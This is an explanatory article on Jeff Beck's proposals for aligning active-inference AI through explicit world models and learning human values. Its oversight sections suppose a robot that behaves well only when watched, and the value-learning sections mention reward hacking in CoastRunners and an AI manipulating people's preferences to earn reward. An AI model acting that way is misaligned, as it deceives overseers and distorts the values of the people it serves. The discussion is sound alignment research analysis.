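# Jeff Beck on the prospects for aligning active-inference AI systems

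## Who is Jeff Beck, and what is an active-inference agent?

Jeff Beck is a computational neuroscientist who builds mathematical models of what brains compute. He argues that artificial intelligence needs explicit probabilistic models of the world and that making neural networks ever larger will not supply them. Part of his argument is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. Beck thinks that people and machines need a common way of representing the world, and that nobody can infer a person's values from behaviour alone. He would derive an AI's goals from a statistical estimate of the outcomes people already bring about, then change those goals in small steps.

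The systems Beck discusses are based on active inference, a framework that grew from the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An active-inference agent perceives by updating a probabilistic model of its surroundings, and it acts to reach preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty. The framework is relevant to alignment mainly because the model represents the agent's aims as a probability distribution that a designer can write down and edit.

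### Career and company

Beck took a PhD in mathematics at Northwestern University. He studied pattern formation, in particular combustion synthesis, the burning of materials that never turn to gas, as he recounted in *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models* (2025), an interview for Tim Scarfe's podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). He also recalled a talk by the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani on the Dirichlet process prior, which Beck saw as the scientific method in the form of an algorithm. The prior is a rule for sorting data when nobody knows in advance how many kinds of thing there are. A new observation joins an existing group if it is similar enough, and otherwise it can start a new one.

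His research since then has dealt with decisions under uncertainty in humans and animals, and how the cortex could represent uncertainty and learn from it, according to the notes for MLST's *DR. JEFF BECK* (2023). *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025) lists Beck's affiliations as Duke University's neurobiology department and Noumenal Labs.

Noumenal Labs (2025) introduced itself on the social network Bluesky in January 2025, describing its work as time-series modelling, continual learning and "causal physics discovery", which means finding the objects in raw data and the rules by which they interact. The white paper, which followed in February, sets out design principles and reports no experiments. The more technical work is in the preprint *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which Beck wrote with Maxwell Ramstead,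 the white paper's first author.

The company has since turned to robots. Noumenal Labs' *Robotics Systems Research Engineer*, a job advertisement online in June 2026, describes a platform on which people steer outdoor robots remotely, producing data for probabilistic world models. Capital Factory's *Noumenal Labs*, a start-up profile, reports that the company is based in Dallas, has raised $1.4 million, and has a first commercial partnership to manage vegetation on solar farms across Texas. Neither text names Beck, so they indicate where the company is heading but reveal little about his role. Managing vegetation with human-supervised robots also poses few of the alignment problems Beck discusses.

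### Bayesian inference and the two cues

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising beliefs. You start with a probability for each hypothesis, multiply it by how probable the new data would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescale so the results add up to one. Beck regards this as the right way to reason about the empirical world. For evidence that brains also reason this way, he credits behavioural experiments by other researchers, especially those on cue combination.

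In such an experiment, a person gets two cues about the same thing, such as a flash and a click that mark one location. The experimenter changes how reliable each cue is from trial to trial. Suppose the visual and sound estimates scatter around the true location with standard deviations of 1 and 2 degrees. Suppose also that the errors are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), and that the person starts with no idea where the source is.

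Bayes' rule then weights each cue by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Vision has precision 1/1² = 1 and hearing has 1/2² = 0.25, for a total of 1.25. The weights are 1/1.25 = 0.8 for the flash and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for the click. The variance of the combined estimate is 1/1.25 = 0.8, lower than the variance of 1 for vision alone. If the flash seems to come from 10 degrees and the click from 15, the best estimate is 11. If the flash is blurred until its standard deviation is also 2, the weights become equal and the estimate moves to 12.5.

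Beck finds it compelling that people shift their weights in roughly this way on each trial, without knowing beforehand which cue will be more reliable. He is careful about calling this "optimal", because some information is lost between the screen and the brain, and people combine well only what is left. The tasks are decent evidence that the nervous system keeps track of reliability. But because they are low-level sensory and motor tasks, they are much weaker evidence that people plan or hold values in a Bayesian way, and alignment is mostly about plans and values.

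Beck's own research was on the mechanism. Wei Ji Ma, Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget showed in *Bayesian Inference with Probabilistic Population Codes* (2006) that noisy neurons could combine cues by addition. A cortical neuron's spike count varies from one presentation to the next, roughly following a Poisson distribution. Under that kind of noise, the log probability of each possible location is a weighted sum of spike counts, up to a constant. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their logs, so a third group of neurons that adds the visual and auditory spikes encodes the combined distribution, provided the two input groups share the same tuning. In the example above, the visual group would fire four times as many spikes as the auditory one.

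### From beliefs to actions

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) extends the same logic from perception to action. A hypothetical robot illustrates the steps.

The robot is at the entrance to a dark warehouse corridor. Its generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce the data the robot observes, includes a 90% chance that the path is clear and a 20% chance that the camera is wrong in the dark. The camera then indicates an obstacle. Under the model, the probability of that reading was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Belief updating by Bayes' rule lowers the chance of a clear path to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%.

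Surprise is the negative log probability of the observation, here −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. In a large model nobody can compute it exactly, because that means summing over every combination of hidden causes. Active inference therefore works with variational free energy, a quantity that never falls below the surprise:

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E(ln p(o | s))

Here s is the hidden state, o the observation, p the model and q the agent's current belief. E is an average over that belief. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. The first term, complexity, grows as the belief moves away from what the agent assumed before. The second, accuracy, measures how well the belief accounts for the observation. If the robot ignored the camera and stayed at 90%, F would be 1.47. Moving to 69% lowers F to 1.35, which equals the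 surprise and is the lowest value any belief can give.

The remainder at that floor measures how badly the whole model fits. Beck gives the example of a cat that walks into a warehouse run by a system with no model of cats. The system's surprise rises sharply, and it stops. It then sends a picture of the cat to a large library of models, gets back several candidates, and watches the cat until one of them fits.

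To choose an action, the agent has to score observations it has not yet made. It gives each plan an expected free energy and takes the plan with the lowest:

G(plan) = D(q(o | plan) ‖ p(o | preferred)) + E(H(p(o | s)))

The first term is risk, the divergence of the outcomes the agent predicts from the outcomes it prefers. The second is ambiguity, the average uncertainty that would remain about the observations if the agent knew the true state of the world. H stands for entropy, the measure of that uncertainty. Bad sensors and dark rooms raise ambiguity, and switching on a light lowers it.

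Suppose the robot can also take a lit corridor, where the camera is always accurate but the chance of a clear path is only 60%. The table gives the scores for two versions of the robot, one whose preferred outcome distribution puts 90% on the reading "clear" and one whose distribution puts 99% on it.

| Preferred share of "clear" | Corridor | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
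| 90% | lit | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 90% | dark | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 99% | lit | 1.18 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 99% | dark | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.13 |

The first robot takes the lit corridor because the readings there will be reliable, even though the path is more likely to be blocked. The second takes the dark one. Both have the same beliefs about the corridors and the camera, and only their preferred distributions differ. An agent's beliefs are therefore p(s), p(o | s) and whatever the model contains about the effects of actions, while its preferences are p(o | preferred). The preferred distribution plays the same role as a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes in other kinds of AI. Friston and colleagues point out that expected free energy can be rearranged into expected value and expected information gain, where value is the log of the preferred probability.

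The separation between beliefs and preferences is less absolute than it looks in the table. In this framework preferences are formally prior beliefs, so both are probabilities in a single model. The designer, not the arithmetic, marks some of those probabilities as knowledge and others as wishes.

Ramstead and colleagues distinguish a model, which represents data, from an agent, which also interacts with the process that generates the data. Beck draws a looser distinction in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026). If an agent is anything that turns inputs into outputs according to a policy, then a rock is one. People usually mean something that plans and reasons counterfactually, but an observer who sees only behaviour can never be sure that it does. Beck's working answer is to compare descriptions of the behaviour. If a plain input-output function needs a huge number of parameters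 to match the behaviour and a planner needs about 40, he chooses the planner description and calls the thing an agent.

### Why not just fit a function?

Function approximation means fitting a flexible mapping from inputs to outputs, as standard neural networks do, without specifying what produced the data. Beck distinguishes it from energy-based modeling by what the cost function applies to. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the cost function applies to inputs and outputs, and training adjusts only the weights. In an energy-based model, it also applies to internal states, so the procedure has to find good values for the hidden variables as well as the weights. His usual example is the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few hidden numbers and rebuilds it from them, with a penalty if those numbers stray from a chosen distribution. A fully Bayesian model keeps a whole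 distribution over the hidden variables, whereas an energy-based model needs only their single best value.

For alignment, the important difference is where an agent's goals are represented. A robot that learns to put away groceries by copying human movements encodes its beliefs and goals together in the same weights. Active inference keeps them separate, but so does model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans with a learned world model to earn reward. Ramstead and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of active inference to the actions an agent takes to improve its own model.

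Beck thinks function approximation is insufficient mainly because of what invention requires. He told Machine Learning Street Talk in December 2025 that a very large network with the right data will acquire an implicit, more or less correct picture of the world, which is enough for prediction. But an engineer who knows how a wing creates lift and how a jet engine creates thrust can combine the two to make an aeroplane. Beck thinks this takes a model with explicit parts and relations (an object-centred model), and that a purely predictive system can only rework old solutions. The white paper also distinguishes predicting the next data point from explaining compactly why it came out as it did.

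The argument from invention looks weaker than the argument from explanation because it relies on a forecast of what networks will fail to do. A month later, Beck himself said that when a critic names something an algorithm can't do, somebody tends to train it to do that. The argument from explanation doesn't assume any limit on ability, since a network could invent a new aircraft while its goals remained hidden in its weights.

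Beck concedes that most active-inference models are small toys in grid worlds, partly because Bayesian inference has been hard to scale and partly because the field spent much of twenty years showing how widely its mathematics applies. He thinks this is changing because of faster approximate methods. One of his favourites is the normalizing flow, which converts a simple distribution into a complicated one, such as a distribution over images. Normalizing flows are a deep-learning tool, so the systems Beck wants to build would contain function approximators, with an explicit probabilistic model around them.

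### Where Beck has set out these views

- **16 October 2023.** An interview with MLST on the Bayesian brain. The show notes list active inference, emergence and the steering of emergent systems among the topics.
- **20 February 2025.** The white paper by Ramstead and colleagues, with Beck as last author, which makes a common representational format a prerequisite for alignment.
- **April 2025.** A second interview on the same podcast. Its show notes cover the limits of language models and the claim that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's beliefs from their reward function.
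- **31 December 2025.** The Machine Learning Street Talk interview on cue combination, object-centred models and the source of reward functions.
- **25 January 2026.** The Machine Learning Street Talk interview on agency, AI risk and the estimation of goals from human outcomes, also out as a podcast episode under the title *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026).

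## Would an explicit world model make an AI easier to understand and align?

Maxwell Ramstead, Candice Pattisapu, Jason Fox and Jeff Beck argue in their 2025 white paper that it would. They start from the grounding problem, which asks what gives a system's internal symbols their meaning. In their view, today's large models have their grounding in words and people have theirs in the physical world. Set out as premises and a conclusion, their argument is:

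1. People and machines can understand each other only if they represent the world in a common format.
2. Language is a poor choice of format, because it describes both the world and human thought badly.
3. People already represent the world as physical objects that interact, because they evolved among such objects.
4. Designers who want machines that people can understand should therefore build them out of models of physical objects.

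Ramstead and colleagues call the common format a prerequisite for "authentic alignment", but meeting a prerequisite doesn't guarantee the result. A burglar and a homeowner can have roughly the same model of the house, and this doesn't make the homeowner any safer. The premises don't support the stronger claim in the white paper's conclusion that common ground "enable[s]" alignment.

It is debatable whether a machine must represent the world as people do in order to do what they want. Pocket calculators do exactly what people want without any such representation. The requirement is more plausible for a machine that has to act on a request like "tidy the warehouse", because it must distinguish much the same things in the warehouse as the speaker does.

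Beck argues against relying on language for people and AI systems to understand each other, citing a common experience in psychology. Experimenters build an accurate model of how someone made a series of choices, then ask the person why. The answer sounds reasonable but contradicts the model. This is a good reason to distrust people's reports about their own thinking, but a weaker reason to reject language as a way to reach understanding. Beck's own account of how people discover each other's values relies on conversation.

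The evolutionary premise relies on Bayesian mechanics, the theory that anything that persists in an environment comes to model it. Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk in December 2025 that a cell has a model of its chemical soup, or at least behaves as if it had one. That qualification matters because survival requires behaviour that fits the surroundings, and many internal arrangements could produce it. The theory alone therefore doesn't establish which format a brain uses. Research on young children's intuitions about physical objects, which the white paper also cites, is better evidence on that question.

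Alignment also needs concepts such as consent, harm and intention, which are not physical objects. The white paper's answer is that people build complicated ideas by combining and extending simple physical ones, as when they picture curved space-time as a heavy ball on a rubber mat. But Beck has given a reason to doubt that this is easy. He thinks a large-scale variable is good if he can describe how it changes over time with an equation, as with the pressure of a gas. He said that intention explains a lot of behaviour but is only useful in this sense if people understand how it changes, and he finds that hard.

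### Objects, boundaries and forces

An object-centred model begins by deciding where one thing stops and the next begins. The tool for this is the Markov blanket, a set of boundary variables that separates the inside of an object from its environment. If z stands for the internal variables, b for the boundary and s for the environment, then b is a Markov blanket when:

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)

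Once you know the boundary, you learn nothing more about the environment by studying the inside. The inside and the environment affect each other only through the boundary. A volume of gas contains an enormous number of particles, but we can treat it as one object because its temperature, pressure and density are enough to predict its effect on its surroundings.

Interactions between objects are sparse, because most things touch only a few others at a time. A scene with 100 objects has 4,950 possible pairs, but if each object touches three others, only 150 of those pairs interact. Beck contrasts this with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, which relates every word in a text to every other word many times.

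Composition means the model can predict how two objects will interact even if it has never seen them together. With 1,000 kinds of object, there are 499,500 pairs of different kinds, far too many to learn one at a time. Physics avoids the problem by describing every mechanical interaction in terms of forces, so one description per kind of object is enough. Beck would generalise the idea of a force and learn the generalised forces from data. A system that had learned about books in houses and benches in parks could then predict what happens when someone puts a book on a bench. If the system has only seen an object sitting on a shelf, it should be very uncertain about what a bowling ball would do to that object.

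With this structure, an overseer who wanted to know why a robot swerved could look up which objects were interacting at that moment and what the robot expected them to do.

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the statistics of its boundary. This is awkward for alignment, because two agents with the same boundary statistics are of the same type whatever goes on inside them. The type also depends on the environment, since the boundary statistics reflect the environment's effects on the object as well as the object's effects on the environment. If one robot behaves well because a supervisor is watching and another would behave well regardless, the method puts them in the same category as long as the supervisor stays.

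### The cat in the warehouse

Beck credits a colleague with the example of the cat in the warehouse. The table lists the example's steps alongside what an overseer could inspect if the designers exposed the relevant variables.

| What the robot does | What an overseer could read |
| --- | --- |
| Its surprise rises, because none of its models predicts the moving shape | The surprise score and the part of the scene that raised it |
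| It stops | The threshold that triggered the stop |
| It sends a picture to a server with a large bank of models and gets back seven or eight candidates | The picture and the list of candidates |
| It watches the animal and compares each candidate's predictions with what happens | The probability of each candidate after each observation |
| It keeps the cat model and sends the others back | The new model and its predictions |

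Suppose there are eight equally likely candidate models, two of which describe kinds of cat. The animal then jumps onto a high shelf, which has a probability of 0.5 under each cat model and 0.05 under each of the other six. Bayes' rule raises the probability that the animal is some kind of cat from 25% to 77%, and a second such jump raises it to 97%. An overseer could follow the whole calculation, and could intervene if the robot were about to settle on "rolling box" with a probability of 60%.

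Beck also sees a saving in size, since the robot doesn't need to carry a model of everything it might ever meet.

But the alarm only detects a poor fit. If a worker crouches under a tarpaulin and looks just like a covered pallet, the pallet model may fit well and surprise may stay low. The robot would then be confidently wrong, and the overseer would get no warning. The cat model describes how cats move but not how much a cat matters, so the robot also needs a separate preference for not hurting the animal, which the object-centred format doesn't supply.

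In January 2026, Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk about a robot that encounters a beach ball for the first time. A robot that freezes at anything new is useless, so he would like it to poke the ball, as a child would. But he added that the most informative experiment might be to kick the ball as hard as possible, so people should test the robot in simulation first. The drive to experiment, which the white paper describes as active inference's main strength, can therefore also cause harm, though an overseer who can read the planned experiment has a chance to veto it.

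### Detecting a planner from outside

If a system's beliefs and plans are not written down anywhere, an overseer has to infer them from its behaviour, and Beck thinks behaviour can never prove that a system plans. For example, an agent running a Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures and takes the action that leads to the best ones. An outside observer sees only a series of inputs followed by an action, which would look the same if the agent were using a sufficiently large table of inputs and actions. The programmer knows that the agent is planning, but only from having written the search.

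An overseer can inspect the system's internals or fall back on Beck's rule of choosing the simplest description that fits. Beck would also measure agency by degree, according to how sophisticated the internal states must be to explain the behaviour. One candidate measure is transfer entropy, which measures how much one variable's past helps predict another's future.

This is reasonable science, but it's a bad way to look for hidden goals. Suppose one hypothesis is that the system behaves well, and another is that it behaves well only when someone is watching. If every test takes place under observation, both hypotheses give the results the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. A preference for simplicity then favours the first hypothesis, because the second adds a condition without improving the fit. Beck's measure doesn't solve the problem either, because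 the internal states it examines belong to the observer's fitted model, and Beck and Ramstead describe such variables as "possibly fictive".

Beck's argument about planning is an argument for having access to an AI's internals. An explicit world model would make that access easier, but his argument doesn't show that it's the only way.

### What Beck and Ramstead have built

The algorithm in Beck and Ramstead's 2025 preprint is the closest thing to a working version. It takes measurements of many small elements and labels each one, at every moment, as part of an object, a boundary or the environment. An element's label can change over time, but it can't go from object to environment without passing through boundary. Because labels can change, the algorithm can follow a flame, which moves through material without carrying it along. The algorithm looks for the labelling that makes the overall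 motion simplest. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and reported the run with the best score for fit and simplicity.

They tried it on four simulated systems:

- **Newton's cradle.** Five hanging balls swing and collide. The most common solution made the moving balls the object, the nearly stationary balls the environment, and the balls caught in a collision the boundary. In the next most common, the stationary balls were the boundary between a moving object on one side and the environment on the other.
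- **A burning fuse.** The data were 200 flame histories, each sampled at 200 places and 800 moments. The algorithm picked out the flame as an object and compressed the whole process to about six dimensions.
- **The Lorenz attractor.** A single point moves chaotically between two looping regions. The algorithm called one region the object, the other the environment, and the passage between them the boundary.
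- **A simulated cell.** Particles gather into a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects and the algorithm used five, including separate objects for the early and late forms of the membrane.

These results are encouraging, but they come from toy problems. For comparison, Beck and Ramstead ran an older method, which uses fixed boundaries, on the cradle, and it found one object centred on the middle ball however the balls moved. They did not compare their algorithm with a deep network. They also warn that this version "cannot be relied upon for prediction". It treats the motion as linear and any departure from that as noise, and its labels drift towards uniformity when no new data arrive.

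The results also show how learned variables can differ from human concepts. The cradle has two sensible descriptions, and a person who assumes one will misread a machine that uses the other. In the fuse, the variable attached to the flame tracked the heat it released, while the variable attached to the environment tracked where the flame was, so anyone looking for the flame's position in the flame's own variable would have missed it. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, although these scored worse. The algorithm also doesn't name the groups of particles it finds. Beck and Ramstead looked at the groups and chose words like "nucleus" and "membrane".

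### Is an explicit agent easier to read than a network?

Other researchers have argued for active inference on grounds of interpretability. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, relays the argument that these agents are interpretable by construction because they expose their uncertainty and the alternatives they considered. *BRAIN* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that manages mobile-network resources. The agent displays its beliefs about hidden conditions such as congestion, and divides the score for each action into a part for reaching its goals and a part for reducing uncertainty. This information is useful, but displaying it doesn't establish whether it helps an engineer catch a bad decision sooner.

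A fair test would take an explicit agent and a deep network of equal skill, plant the same faults in both, and count how many overseers find in each. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, using a language model to explain an active-inference agent's actions. The experimenters reduced the agent's seven numerical actions to three coarse labels before the language model saw them, so it was explaining a less detailed version of the agent's choice. They also wrote down their criterion for a wrong action only after running the experiment, and they acknowledge that their figures don't isolate a property of the model. The experiment therefore can't settle how readable such agents are, but it does identify a practical weakness, since users who rely on a language model to understand an explicit agent also depend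 on the accuracy of its explanations.

Size is another problem. Beck expects a model of the inside of a house to consist of thousands of little models, and he imagines an agent using 10,000 of them in a single scene, which is too many for anyone to read. Sparsity helps, since an overseer can check only the few objects involved in a decision, but only if each little model is understandable. The podcast's host, Tim Scarfe, raised the example of DreamCoder, a system that learns to write programs, some of which are very hard for people to follow even though every line is explicit. Beck thought there were probably ways around this, such as learning from large collections of well-written code. That may be right, but designers would then have to train for readability, because an explicit format doesn't guarantee it.

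But work on neural networks gives Beck some support. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026) says the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining the mechanisms inside networks, towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Beck's distrust of self-report also seems to apply to machines as well as people. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an overseer to read.

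The same research also suggests that overseers need not choose between explicit models and black boxes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, into ordinary text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved tool for reading the concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers. In their tests, which they describe as early, it recovered the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than previous versions. These tools work on language models with far wider abilities than any system in Beck and Ramstead's experiments.

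Separating beliefs from preferences is still an advantage of an explicit agent, because the agent computes its actions from those labelled variables. Researchers who study a network have to find a readable signal and then show that the network uses it.

How much of that advantage a real robot would keep depends on perception. Beck wants his systems to start from raw pixels because he considers it cheating to give them an image already divided into objects. A neural network would therefore sit between the camera and the probabilistic model. If that network mistakes the worker under the tarpaulin for a pallet, the overseer will find a clear belief in a pallet and a sensible plan based on it. To find out where the belief came from, someone would have to look inside the network with tools like those Lindsey's team is developing.

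## How could a machine learn what people want?

An agent with a readable model of the world still needs a goal, which people usually supply by writing a reward function by hand. Beck thinks this works for chess and Go, where winning is the only aim, but goes wrong in more complicated situations. His example in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models* (2025) is a self-driving car that loses 10 points for hitting a squirrel and 50 for hitting a cat. Somebody made up those numbers, although most people would agree that hitting the cat is worse.

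The numbers matter because they determine what the car does in situations the designer never considered. With these penalties, the car would hit four squirrels to avoid hitting one cat. Hitting a squirrel for certain would count the same as a 20% chance of hitting a cat. If each minute of delay adds a penalty of 1 point, the car would wait nine minutes for a squirrel to move, but not eleven.

Beck's other example is an order to end world hunger, which a machine could carry out by killing everyone. He compares relying on rewards to making wishes with a malevolent genie, and admits that people are sick of the example. A harmless version has already happened in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention an AI agent that got a high score by crashing round in circles without ever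 finishing the course.

Beck doesn't expect philosophy to supply the right numbers, because he sees no neutral way to decide whose values are better. AI systems could avoid the problem by predicting the consequences of each option and leaving the decisions to people. Beck thinks this would be fine, but that people want machines that can act on their behalf. Such a machine would have to find out what those people value.

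### Why watching people isn't enough

The obvious approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which means estimating the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Beck's objection is that an action depends on beliefs as well as values. Suppose a person takes whichever action a has the highest expected utility:

U(a) = Σ p(s) × u(s, a)

Here p(s) is the probability the person gives to state s, and u(s, a) is how much they value taking action a in that state. An observer sees only which action the person chooses. If we multiply each p(s) by a positive weight, chosen so that the probabilities still add up to one, and divide each u(s, a) by that state's weight, the weights cancel. Every action keeps its score, so the person behaves as before.

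Two people deciding whether to carry an umbrella show how this works. The gains and costs are relative to leaving it at home.

| Person | Chance of rain | Gain if wet | Cost if dry | Expected gain from carrying it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 20% | 10 | 2 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Ben | 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3.2 = 0.4 |

Anna and Ben both take an umbrella. Anna thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet, while Ben expects rain about half the time and minds getting wet less. Weighting rain by 2.5 and dry weather by 0.625 turns Anna's numbers into Ben's.

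Watching them for longer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose they both hear a forecast that is twice as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. Anna's chance of rain falls to 11% and Ben's to 33%, and both now leave the umbrella at home. Any forecast they interpret in the same way will lead them to the same choice.

A bet might separate them. If a ticket pays £1 when it rains, Anna should pay up to 20p for it and Ben up to 50p. But this works only if a pound is worth as much to them on a wet day as on a dry one, which is itself an assumption about their values. So Beck is right that actions alone can't separate beliefs from values, although adding a fairly mild assumption is sometimes enough to separate them.

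### Talking until only values are left

Beck's remedy copies what people do when they disagree about a decision, which is to ask each other why. One person lists the facts that make them expect a plan to work, and the other mentions a fact the first missed. They continue until each has a good model of how the other forms beliefs. Beck concludes that if they still disagree, their reward functions must differ.

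Suppose Anna and Ben look up the weather records and agree that the chance of rain is 20%. Ben's expected gain becomes 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 3.2 = −1.76, so he leaves the umbrella at home, while Anna still takes hers. Now that they agree about the weather, their choices reveal a difference in values that their earlier behaviour had hidden. This is a good argument for Beck's method. It also means that an AI system shouldn't treat people's agreement about what to do as evidence that they share the same goals.

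The method depends on people's explanations of their own behaviour, which Ramstead and colleagues call "one of the least reliable forms of data". An exchange limited to predictions should be more reliable than one that asks for reasons, because an observer can compare Ben's stated chance of rain with the weather records but has no similar record of his motives. Beck's version, though, begins by asking for reasons. Neither version offers much protection against someone who gains by lying.

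Talking with people to learn their values can also change those values. When Tim Scarfe asked Beck about his approach to alignment, Beck joked that he likes to learn how people came by their values and then convince them to adopt his. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values. They also describe a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of a well-known puzzle about rational choice. After the experimenters argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds about which was rational.

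*Human-AI Alignment*, a conference tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), presents a way to include such changes in the mathematics. The model, from Micah Carroll and colleagues, gives the person a cognitive state made up of preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgements. This state can change over time, and the AI's actions can influence it. The designer then has to decide whether the AI should serve the preferences Ben had before a conversation or the ones he has afterwards. If the AI earns reward for ending disagreements, it can earn as much by persuading Ben to hate rain as by finding out that he doesn't mind it.

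### Modelling what the person believes

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose using a model of a person's beliefs to interpret their feedback. They discuss an earlier experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. The evaluators sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A designer who knew about this mistake could attribute the approval to grasping, which is what the evaluators liked.

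In their mathematics, a person judges things by their features. The feedback on an observation is a weighted sum:

feedback(o) = Σ b(f, o) × r(f)

Here b(f, o) is how strongly the person believes that feature f is present in observation o, and r(f) is how much they like that feature. If the designer knows every b, the feedback gives a set of equations for r.

Lang and Forré give the example of a child, Alice, who cares about four things in a story. She rates four stories:

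- Rule-breaking and a moral lesson: −3.
- Non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson: 1.
- Scariness and a moral lesson: 0.
- Three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons: 4.

The second and fourth ratings show that she gives non-linear storytelling 2 and moral lessons −1, so she must give scariness 1 and rule-breaking −2. Four ratings are enough to predict how much she would like any other mixture of the four features.

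In another example, an evaluator reviews code and never notices a security vulnerability. The believed strength of "vulnerability" is then zero in every sample, so the value the evaluator places on it drops out of the equations. A machine could conclude that the evaluator loves vulnerabilities and still fit the feedback perfectly. One extra sample in which the evaluator spots the vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even if they still miss it in the others.

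This supports Beck's view that knowing people's beliefs makes it possible to recover their values, if the feedback covers enough different cases. But the result is theoretical, and the examples are small. Lang and Forré concede that nobody has an explicit list of the features people care about. They suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model instead, perhaps prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator. They call matching those representations to human beliefs the most speculative part of their proposal.

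### When people make mistakes

Beck's process of elimination has another gap. Once two people share their beliefs, he attributes any remaining disagreement to values, but one of them may simply be bad at working out what to do. Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner, by which they mean whatever turns the reward into actions, biases included. Here are three explanations of why Anna carries an umbrella:

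- She wants to stay dry and plans well.
- She wants to get wet and plans perfectly backwards.
- She wants nothing, and carrying an umbrella is just what she does.

With the details filled in, each explanation can fit everything Anna will ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how she would act in every situation, so more observation can't show which explanation is right. Whatever a machine does on her behalf, its shortfall will be at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

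Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The backwards explanation needs little more than two extra minus signs, and the one in which Anna wants nothing is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person's many particular biases would be much longer than either of these.

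This is a problem for Beck because he tests for agency by choosing the description with the fewest parameters. That test might show that Anna plans, but not whether she likes rain.

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People must share some of these already, because they often agree about when someone is making a mistake. Even a modest assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, would rule out the backwards planner. Two people talking in the way Beck describes would take such assumptions for granted, but a designer would have to write them into the machine.

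### Starting from what people already bring about

In January 2026, Beck outlined a different method on Machine Learning Street Talk, after warning that the discussion had moved well outside his expertise. He would start with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. It assumes that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If someone takes one route to work three times as often as another, the first route's value is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

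The formula allows only for random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people repeat the same mistakes, which biases the estimate. If Ben forgets his umbrella on nine out of ten rainy days, the formula implies that he prefers getting wet, by a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2.

Beck would apply the idea to society as a whole. Researchers would estimate how often human actions and outcomes, such as people going hungry, occur in the long run (their steady state). They would then derive a reward function that leads an AI to produce the same outcomes on average. To improve those outcomes, they would change their distribution slightly and evaluate the consequences.

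Beck skipped the mathematics, but a simple version is short. Let p*(o) be the estimated distribution of outcomes, which becomes the agent's preferred outcome distribution, and let q(o) be the distribution the AI brings about. The reward for an outcome is ln p*(o). The AI maximises its average reward plus the entropy of q:

E(ln p*(o)) + H(q) = −D(q ‖ p*)

The average E is over q, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The AI does best by reproducing p* exactly, which reduces D to zero. If the designer drops the entropy term, the AI maximises only the average of ln p*, and its best policy is to produce the most likely outcome every time. The risk term in active inference is the same divergence, so an active-inference agent would also aim to match p* if its available plans were equally free of ambiguity.

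The table illustrates this with invented hunger rates. The target is the share of people who are hungry under p*.

| Target | Share the AI brings about | Average of ln p* | Entropy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | −0.3251 | 0.3251 | 0 |
| 10% | 0% | −0.1054 | 0 | −0.1054 |
| 9% | 10% | −0.3257 | 0.3251 | −0.0006 |
| 9% | 9% | −0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0 |
| 9% | 2% | −0.1406 | 0.0980 | −0.0425 |

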